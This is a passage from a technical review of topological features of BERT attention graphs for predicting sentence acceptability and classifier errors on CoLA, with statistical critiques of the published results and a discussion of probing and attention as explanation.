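Suppose BERT classifies eight of ten sentences correctly, and its two errors have the lowest and fourth-lowest confidence scores. In a perfect ordering, the two errors would have the two lowest scores.

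| Sentences removed | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy with perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/10 = 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 8/9 = 88.9% | 88.9% |
| 2 | 7/8 = 87.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 6/7 = 85.7% | 100% |
| 4 to 9 | 100% | 100% |

The accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy against the share of sentences removed. A method's score is the area between this curve and the starting accuracy. In the example, the starting accuracy is 80% and the score is 0.142, which is the average gain over the ten steps. A perfect ordering would score 0.169, and a random ordering scores 0 on average.

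For predicting errors, only the ranking of sentences by confidence matters. Kostenok and colleagues distrust BERT's own probabilities because classifiers tend to be overconfident, but a model that is overconfident about every sentence can still be least confident about the ones it gets wrong.

### Comparing two heads

Most of the features are the familiar graph counts, barcode statistics and distances to fixed patterns. Each head has 26 features, which makes 3,744 per sentence, too many to train on with fewer than 10,000 sentences. Averaging each feature over all heads gave an area of 0.079 in English. Using Shapley values to select the two most influential features of particular heads gave 0.087.

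Kostenok and colleagues also added a new feature, the total length of the cross-barcode between two heads. *Manifold Topology Divergence* (2021) introduced the cross-barcode to compare two clouds of points, such as real and generated images. RTD, which Cherniavskii and colleagues used on minimal pairs, is a version for matched points. Cherniavskii and colleagues compared one head's graphs for two sentences, whereas Kostenok and colleagues compared two heads' graphs for the same sentence. Those two graphs have the same tokens, so neither has to be cut.

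In this example, head A has the invented map for "Birds sing", and head B has another invented map for the same sentence. As with RTD, the shared distance is the larger of the two heads' distances.

| Pair of tokens | Head A | Head B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, sing | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| sing, SEP | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| CLS, Birds | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| CLS, SEP | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| CLS, sing | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
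| Birds, SEP | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Both heads have component bars of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and their loops begin at the same distances. Every barcode statistic is therefore the same for both, even though they link different tokens. The minimum spanning tree of the shared graph has edges of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, which total 2.0, while each head's own tree totals 1.2. The component part of the cross-barcode has a length of 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. It would be 0 if the two heads linked the same tokens equally strongly. Unlike the separate barcodes, the cross-barcode thus reflects whether two heads link the same tokens.

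### Results in three languages

The topological scores compete with four other methods:

- **Softmax** uses the probability that BERT gives to its chosen label.
- **MC dropout** runs BERT several times with random parts switched off and checks how much the answer varies.
- **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far BERT's vector for the sentence lies from the average vector of the nearest class, taking into account how much the vectors normally vary in each direction.
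- **Embedding** trains the same confidence network on BERT's output vector instead of topological features.

| Area under the curve | English | Italian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.073 |
| MC dropout | 0.071 | 0.084 | 0.076 |
| Embedding | 0.075 | 0.090 | 0.074 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.083 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Topology, no cross-barcodes | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.080 |
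| Topology with cross-barcodes | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.085 |
| Perfect ordering | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.118 |

With cross-barcodes, which compare attention heads, the area for topological features is 18% larger than the Mahalanobis area in English, 9% in Italian and 6% in Russian. Without cross-barcodes, topological features do only slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance in English and Italian and equally well in Russian, so nearly all of their advantage comes from comparing heads.

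The published areas for a perfect ordering do not match the published accuracies. On a large test set, a perfect ordering has an area of −a ln a, where a is the accuracy. This gives 0.138 for English, 0.125 for Italian and 0.177 for Russian. The Russian figure is much higher than the published 0.118, so the Russian scores may be further from the ideal than the table suggests.

The method is also slow. Computing the features takes about 20 seconds per sentence, even with a graphics processor, so the 527 English test sentences alone would take almost three hours.

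### Choosing the pairs of heads

Kostenok and colleagues searched for useful pairs of attention heads by adding one cross-barcode at a time to the English features and recalculating the area. They report 36 pairs, each with at least one head in the last layer. The areas range from 0.085 to 0.096 and average 0.087, the same as without any cross-barcode. Nine pairs raise the area and 20 lower it. Adding a cross-barcode therefore doesn't help on average, and the gain depends on finding the right pairs. The final version uses the best two.

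They probably found these pairs using the test sentences. They mention only a training set and a test set for each language, and the areas are too large for training sentences. Even a perfect ordering can reach an area of 0.096 only if the model gets at least 10% of the sentences wrong, and a fine-tuned BERT usually makes fewer mistakes than that on its training sentences. If they did choose the pairs on the test set, some of the improvement is luck from picking the best of many attempts.

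Three of the four best pairs have both heads in the last layer, which is some evidence against pure luck, since chance would scatter the best pairs more evenly. A better check would be to choose pairs on one corpus and test them on another. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) reports a similar result for a related measure, which compares the tokens of a prompt with those of the model's response. Certain heads consistently gave higher values for responses with made-up content across datasets, and averaging over ten heads was enough to detect such responses. Kostenok and colleagues do not report whether the best English pairs also work in Italian or Russian.

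### What the test sets can show

The test sets have 527 English, 946 Italian and 984 Russian sentences, the same sizes as the public development sets except for one extra sentence in Russian. At the published accuracies, BERT makes about 79 errors in English, 127 in Italian and 195 in Russian. All the areas depend on where these few errors fall in the ranking.

In the English set, moving one error from the middle of the ranking to the bottom raises the area by about 0.0013. Without cross-barcodes, topology's lead of 0.004 over the Mahalanobis distance is therefore equivalent to moving about three sentences this way. With cross-barcodes, the lead is equivalent to moving about 11 sentences in English, 11 in Italian and seven in Russian.

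Kostenok and colleagues report no error bars. By a rough calculation, the standard error of a single English area is about 0.008, so the lead of 0.015 is about twice as large. Since both methods rank the same sentences, this lead might have been convincing if Kostenok and colleagues had fixed the pairs of heads in advance. Without cross-barcodes, the lead is too small to interpret.

The ranking of the standard methods may not hold for other models either. *ALIEN* (Zabolotnyi, Makarov and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on CoLA, using a separate validation set to choose settings. The score is the probability that a misjudged sentence gets a higher uncertainty than a correctly judged one, so guessing would give 50%. Entropy measures how evenly the model divides its probability between the two labels, and it ranks sentences in the same order as softmax. The last column shows results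 for a small output layer that starts from the entropy and learns from the model's mistakes.

| Model | Mahalanobis distance | Entropy | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 73.6% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| ELECTRA | 79.0% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 62.2% | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.9% | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50.9% | 73.8% | 73.7% |

Entropy beats the Mahalanobis distance on four of the five models, the reverse of what Kostenok and colleagues found for BERT. Computing entropy also takes only a fraction of a millisecond per batch of sentences. Zabolotnyi and colleagues did not test topological features, so it is unknown whether these would still perform better.

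### Why the last layer matters

Kostenok and colleagues conclude from their Shapley values that heads in the last layer contribute most. Cherniavskii and colleagues had found the same for acceptability itself, and the best cross-barcodes also point to the last layer. But the only Shapley plot Kostenok and colleagues provide is for the number of vertices. Taken literally, this is the number of tokens in the sentence, which is the same for every head, so the plot is poor evidence that some heads matter more than others.

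They suggest that the last layer stands out because fine-tuning affects only that layer's weights. Nothing in their setup supports this. They describe ordinary fine-tuning, which updates every layer, with a learning rate of 0.00003, and they do not mention freezing any layers. Proskurina and colleagues also found changes in the lower layers of Russian BERT, although the largest were near the top. It would be more accurate to say that fine-tuning often changes the last layers most.

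### Weighting an ensemble by topology

Another way to deal with errors is to average several models, which works best if the models are accurate and make different mistakes. Proskura and Zaytsev (2024), in *Diversity-Aware Ensembling of Language Models Based on Topological Data Analysis*, used RTD to set each model's weight in the average. They trained five copies of DistilBERT, a smaller BERT with six layers, from different random starting values. For each pair of models, they computed the RTD between the last-layer attention maps for the same text.

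The idea assumes that models with different attention also make different predictions. The 2023 survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* reports that RTD between trained models correlated well with how often their predictions disagreed, but says this needs more experiments.

Their starting point is a formula for the squared error of a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1:

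L = Σᵢ αᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ bᵢⱼ

Here αᵢ is the weight of model i, aᵢ is its squared error, and bᵢⱼ is the average product of the outputs of models i and j. The products are larger when two models give similar answers, so minimising L favours models that are accurate but different from each other.

The topological version replaces bᵢⱼ with RTD, which is larger for models that are less alike and 0 between a model and itself. If RTD is used directly, the formula penalises diversity. Any mixture then scores its models' average error plus a penalty, so the minimum always gives all the weight to the single most accurate model. The published ensemble beats the best single model, so the code presumably converts RTD into a similarity first, but the paper does not describe this step.

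These are the CoLA results:

| Model or ensemble | Accuracy | Area under the rejection curve |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.813 | 0.902 |
| Equal weights | 0.818 | 0.907 |
| Weights from output correlation | 0.819 | 0.904 |
| Weights from topology | 0.823 | 0.910 |
| Weights from topology, subset of models | 0.820 | 0.908 |

Topological weights raise accuracy by 0.005 over equal weights, or about five sentences out of 1,063. Proskura and Zaytsev set the weights and measured accuracy on the same validation sentences, so the gain may not carry over to new ones. The source of these sentences is also unclear. The paper lists 9,594 training and 1,063 validation sentences, which are the sizes of CoLA's public part and its hidden test set, but the method needs labels for the validation sentences, so Proskura and Zaytsev must have used another set or made their own split.

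The areas here are much larger than those of Kostenok and colleagues because they include the area below the starting accuracy. Subtracting each ensemble's accuracy leaves 0.089 for the equal-weight ensemble and 0.087 for the topological one. The topological ensemble is slightly more accurate, but there is no sign that its errors are easier to predict.

Proskura and Zaytsev also paired a strong model with a weak single-layer one. The weak model's accuracy on CoLA was 0.660, lower than a program would normally get by accepting every sentence. The strong model scored 0.813 alone, and the pair scored 0.814 with equal weights and 0.815 with topological weights, a gain of about one more correctly judged sentence at each step.

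## A 2026 comparison with simpler attention statistics

In November 2026, AlMarri compared topological features with simpler statistics of the attention maps, such as how evenly each head spreads its attention. None of the earlier acceptability studies had made this comparison. The simpler statistics scored higher both in and out of domain, with fewer than half as many numbers per sentence. AlMarri also proved two facts about what component bars record, and showed that the usual error margins on CoLA scores may be much too small.

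### Ten bar summaries against four statistics

AlMarri fine-tuned one BERT-base model on CoLA for a single epoch and computed two sets of features from its 144 attention heads. For the topological set, AlMarri averaged the two attention weights between each pair of tokens and found the component bars of the resulting graph. AlMarri then summarised each head's bars with ten numbers, including the sum and mean of the bar lengths, for a total of 1,440 numbers per sentence.

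The simpler set has only four numbers per head, or 576 per sentence, and requires no graph. The next table shows what each one measures, with values for the invented "Birds sing" map from the first section, using the simplest definition of each statistic.

| Statistic | What it measures | "Birds sing" |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How evenly each token spreads its attention, averaged over tokens | 1.11, where even attention would give 1.39 |
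| Attention to self | Average weight on the diagonal of the map | 0.225 |
| Maximum | Largest weight in the map | 0.7 |
| Asymmetry | Average gap between the two directions of a pair | 0.32 |

Before computing any scores, AlMarri removed duplicates and sentences with conflicting labels. A classifier can memorize the label of a sentence that appears in both the training and the evaluation data, and no classifier can match two opposite labels for the same sentence. This left 8,517 of the 8,551 training sentences, 521 of the 527 in-domain sentences and 497 of the 516 out-of-domain ones. A stricter filter removes another three in-domain and two out-of-domain sentences, which raises BERT's MCC by less than 0.003 on each set.

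### Scores and differences

AlMarri gives a 95% interval of 0.464 to 0.623 for BERT's out-of-domain score. A standard formula applied to BERT's counts of right and wrong answers gives almost the same interval. The other intervals in this table are rough estimates from that formula. They assume that each classifier accepts about as many sentences as BERT does.

| Classifier | In-domain MCC | Rough interval | Out-of-domain MCC | Rough interval |
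|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology | 0.585 | 0.51–0.66 | 0.438 | 0.35–0.52 |
| Attention statistics | 0.639 | 0.57–0.71 | 0.508 | 0.43–0.59 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.599 | 0.52–0.67 | 0.545 | 0.46–0.62 |

The attention statistics beat BERT by 0.040 in domain but fall behind it by 0.037 out of domain. Earlier topological classifiers likewise often had a clear gain on in-domain sentences that shrank or vanished on others. Simple statistics can also produce an in-domain gain over BERT, so such a gain is not a sign that topological features in particular are informative.

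BERT's own performance declines out of domain because it misses more unacceptable sentences. It accepts 91% of the acceptable sentences in both sets, but rejects 66% of the unacceptable ones in domain and 59% out of domain.

The intervals overlap heavily, but this is a poor way to compare classifiers that judged the same sentences. If both find the same sentences hard, an unlucky selection of sentences lowers both scores and leaves the difference much as it was. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the differences directly. The standard error of a difference is

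SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

where r is the correlation between the sampling errors of the two scores. The larger r is, the smaller the difference that the data can detect.

| Comparison | In-domain difference | Out-of-domain difference |
|---|---|---|
| Topology minus attention statistics | −0.054 | −0.070 |
| Topology minus BERT | −0.014 | −0.107 |
| Attention statistics minus BERT | +0.040 | −0.037 |

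With the rough standard errors above and r = 0.5, the 95% margin on each difference is between 0.07 and 0.09, and only the interval for topology's out-of-domain deficit against BERT excludes zero. If r is 0.7, which is plausible for two classifiers that use the same attention maps, the interval for topology's out-of-domain deficit against the attention statistics also narrowly excludes zero. The intervals for all in-domain differences include zero at either value of r.

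There is some evidence, though not strong, that the simpler statistics are better than the topological features, at least out of domain. There is no evidence of the reverse, and AlMarri concludes that the results show no predictive advantage for this set of topological features.

A plausible reason for the result is that the component bars use little of the attention map. They record only the links in the spanning tree, about ten of the 55 in an average CoLA sentence, and omit the diagonal. Entropy depends on every weight, and attention to self supplies the diagonal values that the bars omit.

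### Recovering the number of tokens

The first of the two proofs shows that the bar summaries reveal the length of the sentence. A sentence of n tokens has n − 1 finite component bars. If S is the sum of their lengths and M is the mean, then M = S / (n − 1), and rearranging gives

n = 1 + S / M

The formula works whenever at least one bar has a length above zero. In "Birds sing", averaging the two directions gives bars of 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7. Their sum is 1.95 and their mean is 0.65, so n = 1 + 1.95/0.65 = 4. One head is enough to calculate n, and the topological set contains the sum and mean for all 144 heads.

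Cherniavskii and colleagues found a length component in their features in 2022, but it came from features that directly count tokens. AlMarri's proof shows that dropping those features would not remove length information. A classifier that only adds up weighted features cannot divide S by M, but S alone tends to grow with length.

AlMarri also fitted classifiers on sentence length alone to test whether length could explain the scores. These classifiers had no predictive value on these data, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the topological classifier merely learned that long sentences are more often unacceptable, or more often acceptable.

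Length could still help in combination with other features, because a classifier can use it to correct for the effect of length on the bars. The attention statistics could benefit in the same way, because the entropy of perfectly even attention over n tokens is ln n, which also rises with length. A control for this would have to add length to both feature sets or compare sentences of equal length.

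### Circular attention

Averaging the two attention weights between a pair of tokens keeps their total but loses how much of it went in each direction. AlMarri's second proof shows that this can erase whole patterns of attention.

Take three tokens, A, B and C, and let each attend equally to all three. Every weight is 1/3. Now move an amount t of attention around the circle, so that each token attends more to the next one and less to the previous one:

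| Row draws on column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 + t | 1/3 − t |
| B | 1/3 − t | 1/3 | 1/3 + t |
| C | 1/3 + t | 1/3 − t | 1/3 |

Every row still sums to 1, so this is a valid attention map for any t from 0 to 1/3. The mean for A and B is ½ (1/3 + t + 1/3 − t) = 1/3, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Each distance is therefore 2/3 for every such t, and both component bars have length 2/3.

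The map itself changes a great deal:

| Measure | t = 0 | t = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both component bars | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Asymmetry | 0 | 2/3 |
| Entropy | 1.10 | 0.64 |
| Maximum | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Attention to self | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At t = 1/3, each token gives none of its attention to the previous token and two thirds to the next. This changes three of the four simple statistics but cannot change any summary of the bars.

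The same argument works for any table K in which the entry for (i, j) is the negative of the entry for (j, i) and every row sums to zero. Adding K to an attention map gives another valid map as long as no weight becomes negative. The additions cancel when the two directions are averaged, so the graph and all its bars stay the same. For n tokens there are (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent tables of this kind, which is 45 for a sentence of 11 tokens.

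Loop bars would not help, because they come from the same merged graph. Taking the larger weight instead of the mean, as Cherniavskii and colleagues do, would detect the change. In the three-token example, the larger weight rises from 1/3 to 2/3, which shortens both bars from 2/3 to 1/3. This method would still not detect a complete reversal of the circle, because swapping the two directions of every pair leaves the larger weight unchanged.

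It is unclear how much losing direction hurts performance on CoLA. Perez and Reinauer's directed filtration, which keeps direction, did no better than their ordinary one, even though grammar has many one-way relations, such as that between a verb and its object. The proof shows that the bars cannot carry information about direction, but not whether a classifier needs it.

### Resampling by source

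AlMarri's interval for BERT comes from bootstrapping, which draws 497 sentences at random from the out-of-domain set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the MCC. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from many such draws. The method treats every sentence as a separate piece of evidence.

The 497 sentences come from only six linguistics publications, however, and BERT's performance varies widely between them. AlMarri lists the scores under a code for each source, and the codes match the sources and topics in Warstadt and colleagues' description of the corpus.

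| Topic of the source | Sentences | BERT's accuracy | BERT's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax textbook | 210 | 88.1% | 0.711 |
| Passive | 32 | 84.4% | 0.663 |
| Relative clauses | 55 | 81.8% | 0.607 |
| Predication | 82 | 82.9% | 0.565 |
| Gapping | 42 | 69.0% | 0.291 |
| Sluicing | 76 | 64.5% | 0.104 |

Sluicing leaves out everything in an embedded question except the question word, as in "I saw someone, but I don't know who". Gapping leaves out a repeated verb, as in "Bo ate rice and Jo beans". BERT does badly on both sources. On the sluicing article, where about two thirds of the examples are acceptable, it does no better than a program that accepts every sentence.

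Sentences about the same construction tend to be right or wrong together, so 76 sluicing examples carry less information than 76 unrelated sentences. AlMarri therefore repeated the bootstrap by resampling whole sources. Each draw picks six sources, with repeats allowed, and uses all their sentences. The textbook and the sluicing article are each missing from about a third of the draws. BERT's accuracy would be 76% without the textbook and 84% without the sluicing article.

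| Unit of resampling | 95% interval for BERT | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.464–0.623 | 0.159 |
| Source | 0.290–0.673 | 0.383 |

The interval becomes 2.4 times as wide. Miller found an effect of similar size on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the standard error tripled when the calculation accounted for the shared passages.

Resampling sentences gives the right interval for how BERT would do on more examples from these six publications. Resampling sources comes closer to estimating how it would do on publications it has never seen, which is what "out-of-domain" suggests.

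Even the wider interval is unreliable, because it is based on only six groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, below which such methods tend to understate the uncertainty. Warstadt and colleagues also chose the six sources to differ in size, specialisation and date, rather than drawing them at random. The wider interval therefore gives reason to doubt the narrow one, but it should not be treated as a precise replacement.

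### What a gain of 0.03 amounts to

Many MCC gains in this literature are a few hundredths. On AlMarri's out-of-domain set, correcting one of BERT's mistakes raises its MCC by about 0.005, so a gain of 0.03 means correcting about six of the 497 sentences.

Whether a six-sentence lead is meaningful depends on how often the two classifiers disagree. Suppose they disagree on 60 sentences, with the new one right on 33 and the old one right on 27. If the two were equally good, the gap would typically be about √60, or eight sentences, in either direction. A convincing lead would be about 15 sentences, or nearly 0.08 MCC. Even if they disagreed on only ten sentences and the new classifier was right on eight, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine.

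The out-of-domain gain of 0.029 that Cherniavskii and colleagues report for fine-tuned English BERT is of this size, as are the changes between −0.033 and +0.028 that Proskurina and colleagues report. Without the predictions for each sentence, nobody can tell whether any of these differences is more than noise. The large gains over frozen models, which often exceed 0.2, are well beyond what noise would explain.

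None of these intervals include the variation that comes from training, because they all take the trained model as given. Warstadt and Bowman fine-tuned the large version of BERT on CoLA 20 times with different random starting points. Five runs failed, with an MCC of 0, and the other 15 had a standard deviation of 0.032. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) reports 625 such runs, which differed only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training sentences. Their standard deviation was 0.101, partly because some runs failed. The best run reached 0.676, compared with 0.606 and 0.621 in earlier publications that used the same model and set-up.

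The base version of BERT may be more stable than the large one. A topological classifier takes its input from the fine-tuned BERT, so a bad fine-tuning run probably lowers both scores, and the gap between them should vary less than either score. Measuring how much the gap varies requires repeating the whole experiment with several fine-tuned models, because it can't be determined from a single pair of scores that differ by 0.03.

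Source resampling widens the interval around BERT's score, but the interval around a difference between two classifiers could stay narrow if both do poorly on sluicing. AlMarri could not check this for topology because the attention-based classifiers' predictions for individual sentences are not available. Their feature matrices are also missing, which leaves only the overall scores. Other researchers can recalculate the results for BERT and the length controls from the published records, but not the scores for topology and the attention statistics.

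### Limits of the comparison

AlMarri tested only one kind of topological feature. The study leaves out loops and directed graphs, and it uses one BERT model with one random seed. The full feature sets of the earlier studies also contain graph counts and distances to fixed attention patterns, and these might beat the four statistics.

However, some of those extra features, such as link counts, are hardly topological, and the distance to the current-token pattern measures much the same thing as attention to self. Even if the full sets performed better, one would still need to find out which features were responsible.

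The study also did not combine the two feature sets. Topological features could score lower alone and still improve a classifier that already uses the statistics, provided they help it classify sentences it would otherwise get wrong. Training a classifier on the statistics and then adding the bar summaries would directly test whether topology contributes anything new.

It is tempting to set AlMarri's 0.438 beside the higher out-of-domain scores of earlier papers, but the set-ups differ in nearly every respect:

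| Study | Epochs | Merging of directions | Features | CoLA sentences scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlMarri | 1 | mean | ten bar summaries per head | 521 and 497, filtered |
| Cherniavskii and colleagues | 4 | maximum | H0M alone, or all three families | 527 and 516 |
| Proskurina and colleagues | 5 | maximum | all three families and two new features, compressed | 527 and 516 |
| Perez and Reinauer | 4, 10 or 20 | four methods | persistence images | 1,043, pooled |
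| Kushnareva and colleagues | not stated | maximum | Betti numbers at six thresholds | 1,043, pooled, and the hidden test set |

The studies also used different versions of BERT. AlMarri used the version that distinguishes capital letters, as did Proskurina and colleagues. Perez and Reinauer used the version that does not, as did Kushnareva and colleagues.

These choices could matter a lot. Cherniavskii and colleagues scored 0.542 out of domain with H0M alone, which is one number per head, whereas AlMarri's ten numbers per head scored 0.438. The two BERT models did about equally well on their own, at 0.536 and 0.545. The merging method probably doesn't explain the gap, since the mean did at least as well as the maximum in Perez and Reinauer's experiments. Perez and Reinauer's scores rose with longer fine-tuning, so one epoch may have been too short to get the most from the attention graphs.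 But the attention statistics came from the same briefly trained model and still scored higher.

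## Whether the features explain the model's judgments

A feature can predict CoLA's labels without playing any part in how BERT judges a sentence. The topological studies nevertheless invite this line of reasoning:

1. A topological feature of an attention head predicts whether a sentence is acceptable.
2. Therefore the head encodes the grammatical property that makes it acceptable.
3. Therefore the model uses the head when it judges the sentence.

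The scores support the first claim, but the other two don't follow from it. Results from frozen models are decent evidence that attention contains information related to grammar. They don't show whether BERT relies on the heads that topology picks out, and Perez and Reinauer, Proskurina and colleagues, and AlMarri did not alter any heads inside BERT to find out.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a classifier trained on a model's internal states to predict a linguistic property. It may score highly because the states encode that property, or because it has learned the task from other cues, such as which words appear.

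To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Love" might always get tag 17, whether it is a noun or a verb. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising words. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. These are the results for part-of-speech tagging with vectors from ELMo, an older recurrent model:

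| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes tag parts of speech equally well, but the large network could have done so mostly by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

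Most of the topological classifiers are linear, and their features carry no word labels, so the classifiers can't easily memorise words. The convolutional network that Perez and Reinauer used is more flexible, so a control would be more useful for it.

The control task does not transfer directly to CoLA, however, because whole sentences rarely recur the way words do. If every sentence had a random label, no classifier could predict the labels of new sentences better than chance, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance. A more useful control would give each main verb a random label and test whether a classifier can predict it from the features of the attention graph. A high score would mean that the features identify verbs, which could help with CoLA because linguists often reuse a verb in several examples.

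*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks look nothing like natural language, since the best way to solve them is memorisation. Clark and colleagues used a different control, which suits attention maps better. They trained a probe to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, using BERT's attention maps and a standard set of word vectors. The probe was right for 77% of words, but for only 30% when the maps came from a BERT whose layers had random weights. Always choosing the next word was right for 26%.

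The same comparison would work for topological features, because any score from a randomly initialised BERT would have to come from cues such as sentence length and word identity.

### Recovering the model's own verdict

A fine-tuned BERT computes its judgment from the CLS vector after the last layer. By the time the last layer computes its attention, eleven layers have revised the vectors, and the judgment may be largely determined. A classifier that uses last-layer attention could then score well by recovering BERT's judgment, without any independent information about grammar.

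AlMarri's results allow a rough estimate of how many mistakes the topological classifier and BERT share. The 95% interval for the difference between their out-of-domain scores (topological minus BERT) runs from −0.174 to −0.041 MCC. Combined with the intervals for the separate scores, this implies a correlation of about 0.67 between their sampling errors. BERT misjudges 94 of the 497 sentences and the topological classifier misjudges 117. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two would share about 22. If MCC behaves roughly like accuracy here, a correlation of 0.67 means that they share about 75.

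The topological classifier probably repeats most of BERT's mistakes. Some shared mistakes would occur anyway, because certain sentences are hard for any classifier or have doubtful labels. A direct test would be to train the same classifier to predict BERT's judgments instead of the CoLA labels. If it predicted the judgments much better than the labels, it would mainly be recovering BERT's decisions.

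The results from the frozen models are the best evidence against this objection. These models make no acceptability judgments for the features to recover, yet the features still scored well above the baselines.

But these scores do not show that the heads encode grammar itself. BERT learns to predict hidden words during pretraining, and an ungrammatical sentence is usually also an improbable one. The attention graphs may reflect that something in the sentence is unexpected without reflecting which rule it breaks. Adding the sentence's word-probability score to the classifier would test this. If the topological features then stopped improving the classifier's predictions, they would contain little information beyond the sentence's improbability.

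Familiarity with particular phrases can also look like grammatical knowledge. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) tracks small language models as they learn five types of BLiMP pair. The models reached 80% accuracy earlier on pairs whose key phrase, such as "this sketch", had appeared word for word in the training text. On the other pairs, they usually needed another 200 to 600 training steps.

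Another drawback of the frozen results is that a frozen BERT doesn't classify CoLA sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, so there is no judgment for its attention to explain. BLiMP avoids this problem because a frozen model's word probabilities can be used to choose between two sentences.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Even if a head encodes a grammatical property, the model might not use it. Researchers debated a similar issue in 2019, when many papers treated the words with the highest attention weights as the reason for a model's prediction.

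Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions in recurrent networks with a single attention layer. One network rated a film review as negative while attending strongly to the word "waste". They constructed different weights that favoured "was", and the prediction stayed the same. Randomly shuffling the weights on this review changed the output by a median of 0.006. Across the text classification tasks, attention correlated only weakly with how sensitive the output was to each word, with average correlations between 0.08 and 0.47.

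Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a trained network computes its attention weights together with everything else, so replacing them by hand breaks the model. They also argued that it is easy to find other weights that give the same answer when a model reduces a long review to a single number. In their view, attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation".

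They also tested whether the weights carry useful information. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately, and combined its outputs using weights from different sources. The adversarial weights came from a network trained to give the same predictions with different attention. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Film reviews |
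|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Trained recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The trained weights clearly helped, and the adversarial weights matched them only on the anaemia records. Attention weights can therefore contain information about which words matter, even when other weights would give the same prediction.

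Neither study used BERT, but part of the problem also applies to it. In a recurrent network, the vector for "was" already contains information about nearby words, so attending to that vector is not the same as attending to the word alone. The same is true in BERT after the first layer.

Clark and colleagues responded to Jain and Wallace by distinguishing what BERT has learned from what it uses. They wanted to study what it has learned, so they counted a head that tracks a syntactic relation as a finding even if the model does not always use it. The topological results fit this more modest aim much better than the aim of explaining BERT's judgments.

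### Weights and the vectors they multiply

An attention weight affects the model only through the vector it multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the transformed vector of token j. They measure the contribution of token j by the length of αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ). Here is an invented example for the row of "apple" in "Bo ate an apple":

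| Attended token | Weight | Length of vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| ate | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| an | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

SEP has the largest attention weight, but "ate" contributes more than twice as much as SEP. An attention graph would link "apple" most strongly to SEP, while a graph of contributions would link it most strongly to "ate".

Such cases seem to be common in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues ran the frozen model on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that SEP's vector tended to be shorter where its attention weight was higher. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for SEP and −0.06 for ordinary words. SEP's contribution was generally small despite its large weights. Frequent words also had shorter vectors, although their attention weights were not systematically lower.

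All the topological features in the acceptability studies come from the attention weights alone. One could compute the same barcodes from contributions, after rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1. If these barcodes predicted acceptability better than those from the weights, that would suggest that the features reflect information the heads pass on.

### Attention to SEP as a resting state

The heads that Perez and Reinauer found most useful attend mainly to SEP. Clark and colleagues interpret attention to SEP as a way for a head to do nothing, for several reasons. In a head that links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, most words that are not nouns attend to SEP. From about layer 5 onward, changing the attention to SEP has little effect on BERT's predictions. SEP also attends almost entirely to SEP tokens, so it does not seem to collect information from the sentence.

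Perez and Reinauer argue that attention to SEP must be more than a default because their classifier can use it. But default attention can also be informative. Suppose a head links objects to verbs and otherwise attends to SEP. In "Bo devoured the apple", "apple" attends to "devoured". "*Bo devoured" has no object, so every token attends to SEP. The classifier can detect this difference even though SEP adds almost nothing to the head's output.

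The same example shows why a feature can predict acceptability without encoding a grammatical rule. The head responds to whether the sentence has an object, not whether the verb needs one, so it would also attend to SEP in "Bo ate", which has no object but is acceptable.

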